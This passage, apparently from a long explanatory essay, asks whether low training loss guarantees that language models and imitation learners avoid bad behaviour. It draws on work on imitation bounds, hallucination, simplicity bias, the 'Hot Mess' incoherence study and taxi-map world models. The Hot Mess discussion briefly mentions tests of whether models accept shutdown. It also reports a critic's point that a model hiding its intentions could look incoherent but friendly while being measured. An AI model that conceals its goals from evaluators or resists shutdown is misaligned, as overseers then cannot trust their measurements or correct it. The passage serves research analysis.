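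If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and the total reward can't exceed $R$, the imitator earns at most $4RD^2$ less than the demonstrator. This bound grows linearly with the length of the run when every step can earn a reward, because $R$ then grows with the length. A demonstrator who acts partly at random is harder to copy. If every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed to copy them well still grows with the square of the length in the worst case. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs didn't make the imitator worse relative to the demonstrator.

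The guarantee requires that the demonstrator's true policy be among the candidates, an assumption called *realizability*. The set of candidates also mustn't grow with the length, which holds when the same network handles every step, and the imitator must start from the same kinds of situation as in training. The bound on $E$ depends heavily on the number of candidates. For a network with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, a naive count of the possible settings puts the bound below 100% only after about 1.5 trillion independent documents, which is more than the number of *tokens* in Chinchilla's training data. The headline formula therefore gives no useful bound for a model of that size, though better measures of a network's complexity could reduce the number of documents required.

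Realizability is the least plausible condition for a language model, since no network of practical size can represent the distribution of human text exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases without realizability in which some available model has a squared Hellinger distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the source, but training on log loss selects a worse one. For sequences of $H$ tokens, the selected model's squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2H$ until it reaches a constant. The squared distance therefore grows with length again, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

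A model with lower log loss can still allow more bad behaviour, as a made-up example shows. Model A is perfect on 99.9% of prompts and misses by 1 nat at every token on the rest, so its average gap is 0.001 nats per token. Model B misses by 0.0009 nats at every token on every prompt, so it has the lower loss. Over 1,000 tokens, B's gap adds up to 0.9 nats, which is enough for it to produce $E$ in up to 59% of outputs, while A can produce $E$ on at most 0.1% of prompts. If the network is too small to represent anything better than these two, a developer who minimises log loss gets B.

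Rohatgi and colleagues proved that every objective that adds up a loss token by token has this weakness in the worst case. A different statistical method avoids it in principle, but it takes far too much computation. For a simplified class of language models, they showed that no efficient algorithm can remove most of the growth, assuming a standard conjecture from cryptography. So the best guarantee for long outputs applies when the network can represent the source, as at the prediction optimum, but fails for a model at its capacity-limited optimum.

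### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) obtains a much stronger guarantee by changing what the imitator does when it is unsure. The imitator keeps a list of plausible models of the demonstrator, ranked by their probability given everything it has seen. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model on the list gives that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

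For instance, the list might contain two models of an office assistant:

| | Reply | Wait | Delete the file | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the first model is the true one, the assistant never deletes the file, and neither does the imitator, even though it hasn't ruled out the second model. As long as the true model is on the list, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so an action the demonstrator never takes has zero probability. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how unlikely a model must be before it drops off the list. The probability that the true model ever drops off is at most $\alpha$ divided by the model's prior probability. If the prior probability is 1% and $\alpha$ is 0.01%, the bound is 1%.

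Cohen and colleagues also bounded the KL divergence from the imitator to the demonstrator, the reverse of the one that log loss controls. They remark that there may then be events that only the demonstrator would cause, but none that only the imitator would cause. The bound grows more slowly than the number of steps, and the imitator asks for help less and less often.

Their theorem also keeps events that are merely very unlikely under the demonstrator unlikely under the imitator, but this guarantee is weak. With the same 1% and 0.01%, two possible actions and 100 steps, it limits an event's probability under the imitator to less than 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about $e^{-3{,}600{,}000}$. The method may do far better in practice. In a toy simulation with about half a million candidate models, an imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of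 a travel agency. It asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The true demonstrator must be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues admit is infeasible in many settings. The designers must choose $\alpha$ without knowing the prior probability of the true model. The world must respond to an action the same way whoever chose it, and the demonstrator must always be available. Unlike earlier results, though, the theorem doesn't require the environment to restart after a mistake.

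A base model doesn't work like this, because it has nobody to ask when it generates text. A developer could try to approximate the scheme by training several networks and asking a person whenever they disagree, but the networks can share an error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how much of the gap disagreement would reveal by comparing the losses of individual networks with the loss of their pooled prediction. Extrapolating to networks with a trillion parameters, they put the share between 13% and 33%, depending on the family of models. On that estimate, most of the gap would come from errors that all the networks share, which wouldn't prompt the system to ask for help.

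### Which guarantees survive

A small average gap limits both how often $E$ occurs and how far average quality can differ from the perfect predictor's. The curve $1-e^{-\delta}$ bends downwards, so spreading the gap unevenly over prompts can't raise the average rate of $E$ above the limit for the average gap. If the gap averages 0.01 nats per whole output, at most 1% of outputs to prompts from the training distribution contain $E$. For the same gap and any score between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality (a standard result relating KL divergence to differences in probability) puts the model's average within about 0.07 of the perfect predictor's.

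Guarantees for frequent inputs also hold, in a weaker form. A type of prompt that makes up a tenth of the data can have at most ten times the average gap, here 0.1 nats, and the model can produce $E$ on it up to 9.5% of the time. For a type that makes up a millionth, the limit is 10,000 nats, which is too high to rule out any behaviour. The same calculation applies when the users change. If no prompt is more than three times as common in use as it was in training, the average gap at most triples. An attacker who keeps sending the same rare prompt can make it far more common than that, and then this limit no longer applies.

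A guarantee that the model never does something, or that it is safe on every input, no longer holds if there is any gap in loss. Hubinger's argument for HCH had this form if the claim was that well-chosen people would never carry out a catastrophic plan. For a model near HCH in loss, the argument gives only a maximum rate of such behaviour on typical questions. A maximum of 1% could be acceptable for clumsy answers but would be useless for catastrophes, especially if the system answers millions of questions or someone draws many answers and picks the worst.

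Scaling can't realistically shrink the gap in loss enough to guarantee that bad behaviour is very rare. To guarantee from the loss alone that $E$ stays below one output in a million, a developer would need a gap of at most a millionth of a nat per output. For 400-byte outputs, the estimated gap for DeepSeek's model is over six million times larger. If the gap kept shrinking with size and data as in the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, the developer would need about $10^{20}$ times as many parameters and $10^{24}$ times as much data. A credible claim that a trained model never behaves badly therefore has to rest on evidence about which errors it makes.

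## Why a limited model's errors have a pattern

Much of the error in real models is *structured*, meaning that it depends systematically on the input, the training data or the architecture, so mistakes occur together or in predictable places. Too little capacity, training or data can each make a model break a rule that the source never breaks. If a model's whole loss gap came instead from random noise that shifted each probability independently, a developer could cancel most of the noise by training several such models and averaging their predictions. An error rate measured on ordinary prompts would also hold for strange ones.

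### Too little capacity

In a simple example, human demonstrators steer a cart past a post at position 0. Half pass at about −1 metre and half at about +1 metre, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres around each position. The cart hits the post if it comes within 0.5 metres, so a demonstrator would have to stray by five standard deviations to hit it, which happens about three times in ten million.

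A developer now fits a model that can represent only a single bell curve, with an adjustable centre and width. Log loss is lowest when the curve has the same mean and variance as the data. The mean is 0 and the variance is $1^2+0.1^2=1.01$, which makes the standard deviation about 1.005. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, the chance of a hit is

$$\Pr(|x|<0.5)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{1.005}\right)-1\approx 0.38.$$

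Even at the optimum for its limited capacity, the model hits the post in 38% of runs, and its most likely path leads straight into the post. The gap $\delta$ is 1.61 nats, so the bound $1-e^{-\delta}$ would allow hits in up to 80% of runs.

The same family of curves contains a safe model, centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which always passes on the right. Its loss gap is about 99 nats, because it gives almost no probability to the half of the demonstrations that pass on the left. Log loss therefore ranks the model that crashes far above the safe one. The reverse KL divergence, which averages over the model's own outputs, reverses the ranking, with 0.69 nats for the safe model and about 18 for the one that crashes. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) makes this point with the example of drivers who avoid a tree by turning left or right. A bell-curve policy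 fitted with the ordinary KL divergence covers both routes and the space between them, so it often crashes.

Robots have the same problem. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot learned to push a block past an obstacle from 100 demonstrations, half passing on each side. The standard method, minimising squared error (equivalent to fitting a bell curve of fixed width), averaged the two routes, and the robot pushed the block straight at the obstacle. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, avoided this averaging by computing the possible routes first and training a network to choose among them. Their policy succeeded in over 95% of simulated tests, while none of four other methods for learning from recorded demonstrations exceeded 43%. A simple rule that chose among the same routes without learning reached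 79% in familiar settings, so much of the improvement probably came from keeping the routes separate.

A language model can keep "left" and "right" separate because it gives each token its own probability, but it is limited in how much of the context it can use. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the trigram model, a design from the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. In the example, the source produces "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind" equally often. The trigram model predicts the pronoun from "out of" alone, so the best it can do is give "her" and "his" equal probability. It then produces the wrong pronoun half the time, a grammatical error the source never makes.

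Modern models use far more context, but their tokens can still hide information. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and assistants from Meta and Anthropic did no better. The error was in a predictable place, since part of the difficulty is that such a model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, spelled the word out first and correctly counted one.

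### Too little training

Stopping training early also leaves a pattern in a model's errors, because networks learn some regularities before others. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed a *distributional simplicity bias*, in which a network first relies on simple statistics of its input, such as the average brightness of each pixel, then on how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later on patterns among larger groups. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent.) *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) traces the same order in a perceptron, a very simple network, which uses means and variances before more complicated statistics.

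Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with artificial data in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They generated inputs that matched the simple statistics of the training set and were otherwise as random as possible. Networks did well on these inputs early in training but not later. The researchers also edited images of one class so that their simple statistics matched those of another. Early in training, networks treated the edited images as members of the other class.

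An early network's mistakes are therefore systematic, since any input with the right simple statistics can cause one. Suppose people ask whether they may pour two bottles together, and each bottle is equally likely to contain acid or bleach. The source answers "safe" if the contents match and "unsafe" if they differ. Neither word, in either position, carries any information about the answer on its own. For example, half of the questions that mention acid first get the answer "safe". A model that has learned only how often each word goes with each answer will therefore answer "safe" half the time to someone holding acid and bleach.

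Belrose and colleagues' editing experiments used images, but *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) extends the idea to transformers, the type of network behind language models. These results suggest that what a network still hasn't learned when training stops will tend to be complicated dependencies, so errors are likely to remain in rules whose exceptions depend on several facts at once. They don't show that a large model today would fail the question about acid and bleach, which involves a very simple combination.

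### Facts seen once

Even a network with enough capacity and training can't learn facts that its data don't contain. Kalai and colleagues worked out how often this must lead a base model to write falsehoods. They assumed a source that writes only true statements. Let $V$ be the set of true statements, $E$ the set of plausible false ones, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the model writes a statement from $E$.

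Their method turns the model into a judge of truth. The judge receives a statement that is equally likely to come from the source or to be a random member of $E$, and accepts it if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If the judge is wrong at a rate $m$, then

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;2m-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\kappa.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and the total the source gives them.

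The proof is short. The model assigns a probability above $1/|E|$ to each false statement that the judge accepts, so the accepted share of $E$ can't exceed the model's total probability on those statements. The source's probability of writing a statement that the judge rejects is within $\kappa$ of the model's. The model assigns at most $1/|E|$ to each rejected true statement, and so at most $|V|/|E|$ to all of them. The rest of its probability on rejected statements falls on falsehoods. The judge's error rates on false and true statements therefore add up to at most $\varepsilon+|V|/|E|+\kappa$. Their sum is $2m$, since each type of statement makes up half of the test.

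Training tends to make $\kappa$ small, because if a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities by a constant would lower its log loss. A model with $\kappa=0$ is *calibrated* in a weak sense, as a weather forecaster is when the average forecast matches how often it rains.

An example with birthdays shows how tight the inequality can be. Suppose that the source always gives a person's correct birthday, but nothing in the training data reveals it. A calibrated model might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies all the true statements and none of the false ones, which makes $m=1/2$. The inequality then requires an error rate of at least 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess is wrong.

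To find out how often such gaps in knowledge occur, Kalai and colleagues used an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. The fraction of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next item will be entirely new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people mentioned only once, then about 20% of future statements will concern people the model has never met. With $s$ for the share of facts seen once among $N$ training examples, their theorem gives

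$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\kappa$$

for birthdays, with a probability of at least 99%. For 100 million examples, a share of 20% and a calibrated model, the error rate is at least 18%. They also describe an efficient algorithm that stays calibrated and errs about 20% of the time, so the limit can't be much higher in general. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had proved an earlier version, which didn't allow for prompts or for the answer "I don't know".

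The perfect predictor of this source never writes a falsehood, but that truthfulness doesn't transfer to a calibrated model trained on a finite sample. Kalai and colleagues note that matching the source exactly would require a prohibitive amount of data. They also predict where the falsehoods occur. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but they have little data on a birthday that appeared only once, in an obituary. The theorem applies only to arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts.

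The limit also applies only to calibrated models. A program that looked up a fixed list of answers and said "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors, but it would be a poor predictor of text. Developers can train a base model further so that it says "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that current tests discourage this, since nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

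### Common and uncommon answers

A model can also make predictable errors on a task that has a definite procedure and needs no obscure facts. Decoding a *shift cipher*, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, is such a task. Anyone who knows the shift can recover the message exactly, whether it is a proverb or nonsense.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that training a model to predict text affects its performance even on problems that look nothing like prediction. Their preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), covers eleven tasks. On a simple cipher, GPT-4 decoded the message correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely piece of text, but only 13% when it was unlikely. Some of its wrong answers were well-known sayings, such as "We are what we repeatedly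 do." Others contained words like "decryption" and "cipher", which appeared in the instructions but not in the message.

We would expect these errors from a system that combines uncertain decoding with knowledge of what people usually write. Suppose the letters favour "thanking" over "thinking" by 20 to 1, but "thinking" is 100 times as common in such a sentence. The model should then give "thanking" a probability of only $20/(20+100)\approx 17\%$, even if "thanking" is correct. Relying on frequency is a good strategy for an imperfect predictor because it reduces log loss on typical text, but a lower loss there doesn't imply better performance on unusual messages. A perfect decoder wouldn't need to rely on frequency, because the letters would leave no doubt.

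Later studies tested whether explicit reasoning removes the effect. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used ciphers to test two possible causes of difficulty separately, since the shifts that take the most steps to decode aren't necessarily the rarest in internet text. Models that wrote out their steps showed signs of real reasoning, but they still did better when the answer was probable. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained specifically to reason. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but like all the others tested, it was more accurate when the correct output was probable. These results show that training for reasoning can shrink a frequency effect without removing it, though the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current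 ones.

### Errors that change from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to offer evidence against such a pattern. They asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They found that on long tasks, most of the error came from inconsistency between runs.

They gave a fixed model the same task many times and split its error into

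$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and approaches 1 if its average answer is right but individual answers vary. For multiple-choice questions, the main measure used KL divergence, and two other measures gave similar results.

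The main models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down. The researchers ran each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three runs for each set.

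Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on all these tasks. Longer reasoning often indicates a harder question, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with longer-than-median reasoning had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

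Model size had a less consistent effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, the share of error due to variance fell with size, while on the hardest it stayed level or rose, with a good deal of noise. Bias fell at a similar rate for all groups of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest ones. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families mostly showed the same pattern, though for Llama 3 the share due to variance didn't rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

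In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks got bigger, they followed the correct path for longer, and their bias fell faster than their variance. This suggests that the networks learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

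*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* raises a serious objection to the result about length: a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of a question's options, whereas a long argument can make more of them look plausible. Answers would then vary more after long reasoning because of the questions, whatever model answered them. The comparison within each question doesn't rule this out. But the same trend appeared in the software tasks, where the objection applies less directly.

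The evidence about scale is even weaker. The LessWrong writer RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper emphasised the few cases in which larger models were more incoherent. In four of the five groups of questions given to Gemma 3, incoherence fell as model size increased. One of the researchers replied that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. In their current summary, Hägele and colleagues call the finding about long tasks their most robust and describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. They also report a survey in which people ranked more intelligent animals, machines and institutions as less coherent, but it had only 15 participants and so adds little evidence.

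### Why variance isn't harmlessness

Errors with high variance can still have a pattern. The following table applies another of the paper's measures, the *Brier score*, to a question with four options. The score is the squared distance between the model's answer and the right one, so each wrong choice adds 2 points, one for the option the model should have picked and one for the option it picked.

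| Behaviour over many runs | Error rate | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 100% | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A random option each time | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Right in 90% of runs, otherwise always the same wrong option | 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Every error in the last row is identical, yet the measure attributes 90% of the error to variance. In general, if a model makes one particular mistake in a fraction $e$ of its runs and is otherwise right, its error-incoherence is $1-e$. If that mistake were a disastrous action that occurred once in a million runs, the model's error-incoherence would be 99.9999%.

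The cause of such a mistake can also be regular. Suppose one of the ten sets of worked examples leads a model to the same wrong answer every time, and the other nine never do. The model then fails in 3 of its 30 runs, which matches the last row of the table, even though anyone who knew about the faulty set could predict every failure. In the experiment with small networks, the researchers always took the most probable output, so there was no random sampling. The variance came from 4,096 different starting points, and a network restarted from the same point would make the same error.

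The birthday guesses show another way variance can hide a pattern. DeepSeek-V3 gave a new date each time it was asked, so much of its error would count as variance. But Kalai and colleagues can explain why it was wrong every time, so an error was predictable even though the particular date was not.

Variance can be correct behaviour. The definition assumes that each question has one right answer and that the source has no randomness. A perfect predictor that copies people's occasional arithmetic mistakes will vary from run to run, although its loss gap is zero. A commenter under RobertM's post gave the example of games in which the best strategy is to randomise, so an unbeatable player would look very incoherent.

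These measurements don't include how much harm an error does. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, whose errors are almost entirely variance, and asked why anyone should conclude that it won't pursue harmful goals. He also noted that a model hiding its intentions could look incoherent but friendly while people were measuring it. Hägele and colleagues compare inconsistent failures to industrial accidents, which can be very destructive without serving any goal.

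Repeating a task helps when someone can compare the answers before acting on them. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. But a system that deletes a file or sends a payment usually can't average over several attempts. Early errors can also compound on long tasks, as in the older results on imitation learning.

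*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that inconsistency on long tasks has several causes that need different remedies. A model may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its values wrongly even with all the facts. The post proposes repeating the instruction just before a risky decision. If the model then behaves well, it had probably lost track of the instruction. The author expects this to be the most common cause but hasn't tested this.

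The study provides some evidence against one danger, a very capable system with a fixed wrong goal. Another commenter argued in the study's defence that such a system should usually fail in the same way each time, unless it had something to gain by acting randomly. The scattered errors on hard questions don't fit that pattern. But science questions and software repairs would rarely reveal a hidden goal, and whether harmful errors could be coordinated depends on how training selects a model. Hägele and colleagues add that if developers train for the wrong objective, the resulting bias should come to dominate as the other errors shrink.

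The study also measured variance between runs of one trained model, whereas statisticians traditionally measure it between separately trained models. One model's answers can vary a great deal between runs while other models' answers vary in the same way on the same questions. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as they become more capable, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated that separately trained networks share most of their loss gap. A developer who uses one model to check another will therefore tend to miss errors that both learned from the same kind of data.

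## Whether low loss gives a model the perfect predictor's inner workings

Researchers found the errors described above by testing models on particular inputs. Developers also want to know what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried, where two models with almost the same loss can behave very differently.

Suppose a source picks one of two urns at random, without revealing which, and draws balls from it, putting each one back. One urn is 20% red and the other is 80% red. After 100 draws, 80 of them red, one model infers that the balls come from the 80% red urn and predicts red with probability 0.80. Another model has no list of urns and only tallies the colours. It adds one imaginary red ball and one imaginary ball of another colour to its tally, and predicts red with probability $81/102\approx 0.79$. At this point, its loss is on average only about 0.005 nats per draw higher than the first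 model's.

Now someone swaps in an urn that is 60% red. After 60 red balls in 100 draws, the tallying model predicts 0.60. The model with the list still predicts 0.80, because the draws are about a trillion times more likely under the redder of its two urns than under the other. So the model with the lower training loss does much worse on the new urn. Even two models with exactly the same loss can differ completely in contexts that the source never produces.

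Anyone who knew how the two models computed their predictions could have foreseen what they would do with the new urn. The loss doesn't contain that information, as Christiano pointed out to Yudkowsky. If models with low loss reliably computed their predictions the way an ideal predictor does, the transfer claim would have some support even on unfamiliar inputs. Most tests of this idea use small artificial sources, for which researchers can calculate the ideal prediction.

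### Networks that track what an ideal predictor tracks

Consider a coin whose bias could be anything, with every value equally likely. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the ideal probability of heads is

$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2},$$

so an ideal predictor needs to remember only two numbers. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained small networks with a memory on ten prediction tasks of this kind and on four gambling tasks with two slot machines. Each game lasted 20 steps. By the end of training, the networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the ideal ones, and in the examples shown they stayed close when a game ran for 30 steps.

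To compare the computations, the researchers fitted a map from each network's memory to the ideal predictor's memory (for the coin, the counts of heads and tails). The ideal predictor, when started from the mapped memory, gave nearly the same predictions as the network. Mapping in the other direction worked less well, probably because the networks stored more than they needed. An ideal predictor has the same memory after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may not, since its training doesn't reward discarding the order.

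The match in memory is weak evidence by itself, because untrained networks often matched about as well. An untrained network with memory tends to give each history its own state, and a flexible map can then sort those states correctly. The match in predictions is more informative. Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal solution and training reaches it. Networks that saw only the last few steps did much worse.

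Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked inside small transformers. Their sources were *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between hidden states and write a token at each move. An ideal observer can't see the state, so it keeps a probability for each one. With these probabilities in a row $\eta$, it updates them after seeing token $x$ by

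$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of writing $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One source generates two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and repeats. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first one was, so an observer who forgets the first bit can still predict the second as well as possible but can only guess the third. An ideal predictor's beliefs therefore contain more than its next prediction, and the question was whether a network trained only to predict the next token would keep the extra information.

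This source gives rise to 36 possible belief states, and a linear formula could read them off the network's internal activity. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between the ideal beliefs ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) far better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$). The full structure appeared in all the layers combined, but not in any single layer. The same method also recovered the ideal beliefs for another source, where they form a fractal. The match improved as the loss approached its theoretical minimum. Shai and colleagues also cite later work that found the same beliefs in recurrent networks, an older design.

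Someone has since built a transformer by hand that solves the two-bits task perfectly without representing the beliefs in this linear form, so the form must come partly from gradient descent and the architecture, not from low loss alone. The researchers found the results of Bayesian updates in the networks but didn't test whether the networks carry out those updates. Their sources were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They note that for natural language, the full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than the network has, so a model could hold only a compressed version.

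### Training that favours a simpler predictor

The two methods from the urn example also appear in real networks. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on draws from a fixed set of urns, and on similar problems in linear regression and classification. They compared each network with a *memorising predictor*, which predicts as if the balls come from one of the training urns, and a *generalising predictor*, which predicts as if they could come from any urn. The memorising predictor is the prediction optimum for the training source.

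Networks trained on few urns behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Networks trained on an intermediate number generalised at first and memorised later. Further training brought their loss closer to the optimum but worsened their performance on new urns.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, in which the log odds in favour of memorising after $N$ training steps are

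$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss, and $\Delta K$ is its extra complexity, estimated from the size of the compressed code and data and then rescaled with an exponent $\beta$. Early in training, the complexity term is larger, so the network behaves more like the simpler predictor. With the made-up values $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma\Delta L=0.1$ and $\Delta K=10$, the network switches to memorising after 10,000 steps. Halving the advantage in loss delays the switch to 40,000 steps. With enough urns, the advantage becomes so small that the switch may never happen.

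The researchers fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in each setting, and the formula's predictions closely matched the networks' outputs. On average, $R^2$ was 0.97 for regression, the rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and agreement was 92% for classification. But they tested this only on sequences like those in training, in problems where two predictors account for nearly all the networks' behaviour. The formula also describes only outputs, so it can't show that the network computes them the way either predictor would.

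Results on other tasks are less tidy. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) used a task that a network could solve either from examples in its input or from answers stored in its weights. The network ended up with an unexpected mixture of the two. According to the paper, a network's strategy can change later in training even if it looks stable.

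Equal loss can also hide such differences in language models. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared models with the same loss at predicting text and found that they performed differently on later tasks, especially when the loss was nearly optimal. Models improved on those tasks with further training even after their loss had stopped falling. At the same loss, an adversarial training method gave worse results than the standard one, and small models did worse than large ones. More training helped on these tasks but hurt on new urns, so whether it helps depends on the task.

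*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that networks can produce identical outputs from very different internals. It hypothesises that gradient descent tends to split one piece of information across several unconnected parts of a network, and to entangle behaviours that should be independent, so that changing one could disturb another. If this is right, good outputs are poor evidence of well-organised internals, but it remains a hypothesis about networks in general.

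### The taxi map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that an exact predictor has to get the underlying rules right. If a model gives positive probability to all the legal moves and no others after every possible sequence, then it can generate all the legal sequences and no others. But nearly exact prediction implies much less. In a version of Connect-4, two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

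They then trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. Each route gave the start, the destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". The models' top prediction for the next turn was legal almost 100% of the time. The researchers scored legality, not the loss gap. A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97% of tests.

A model with the right map should allow the same onward turns from an intersection however the taxi got there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.05 and 0.50 on this test. The researchers also drew the map implied by one model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct routes with the same rate of random errors looked much better, so random errors don't explain these flaws. The models also performed badly when forced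 to take detours. For one trained on slightly varied shortest routes, forcing the least likely legal turn at 1% of steps cut the share of valid routes from 96% to 64%, and doing so at 10% of steps cut it to 4%.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since examined the internal activity of the model behind the impossible map, a model trained on random walks, and found an accurate map there. They could read the taxi's position from this activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. The model also uses this information. When they changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model chose the turn that would reach the destination from there in 93% of 200 trials, compared with none without the edit.

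They attribute the illegal turns to the model losing track of its position. The model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal space, so the representations interfere with one another. In unfamiliar conditions, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can take over. One such condition is being at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go. These states made up 0.1% of familiar rides but 5.4% of the rides used to produce the impossible map. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of fully legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3%.

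But this defence covers only one of the original models. The other two did much worse on the same measurements.

| Training routes | Number of rides | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Successful rides with frequent forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Slightly varied shortest | 31 million | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99.6% | 63.1% |

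The last two models have the same architecture, so the difference between them comes from the data. Beckmann and colleagues call training data the most important lever. Random walks visit places in more orders and from more directions than shortest routes do. But the random-walk data also included three times as many rides, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from making the network deeper and hardly any from making it wider. It also proposes training a network to predict both the next token and its own next internal state. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, training a deep, narrow model this way raised the share of streets they could recover from 82% to 95%, but raised success on detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

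### Orbits without gravity

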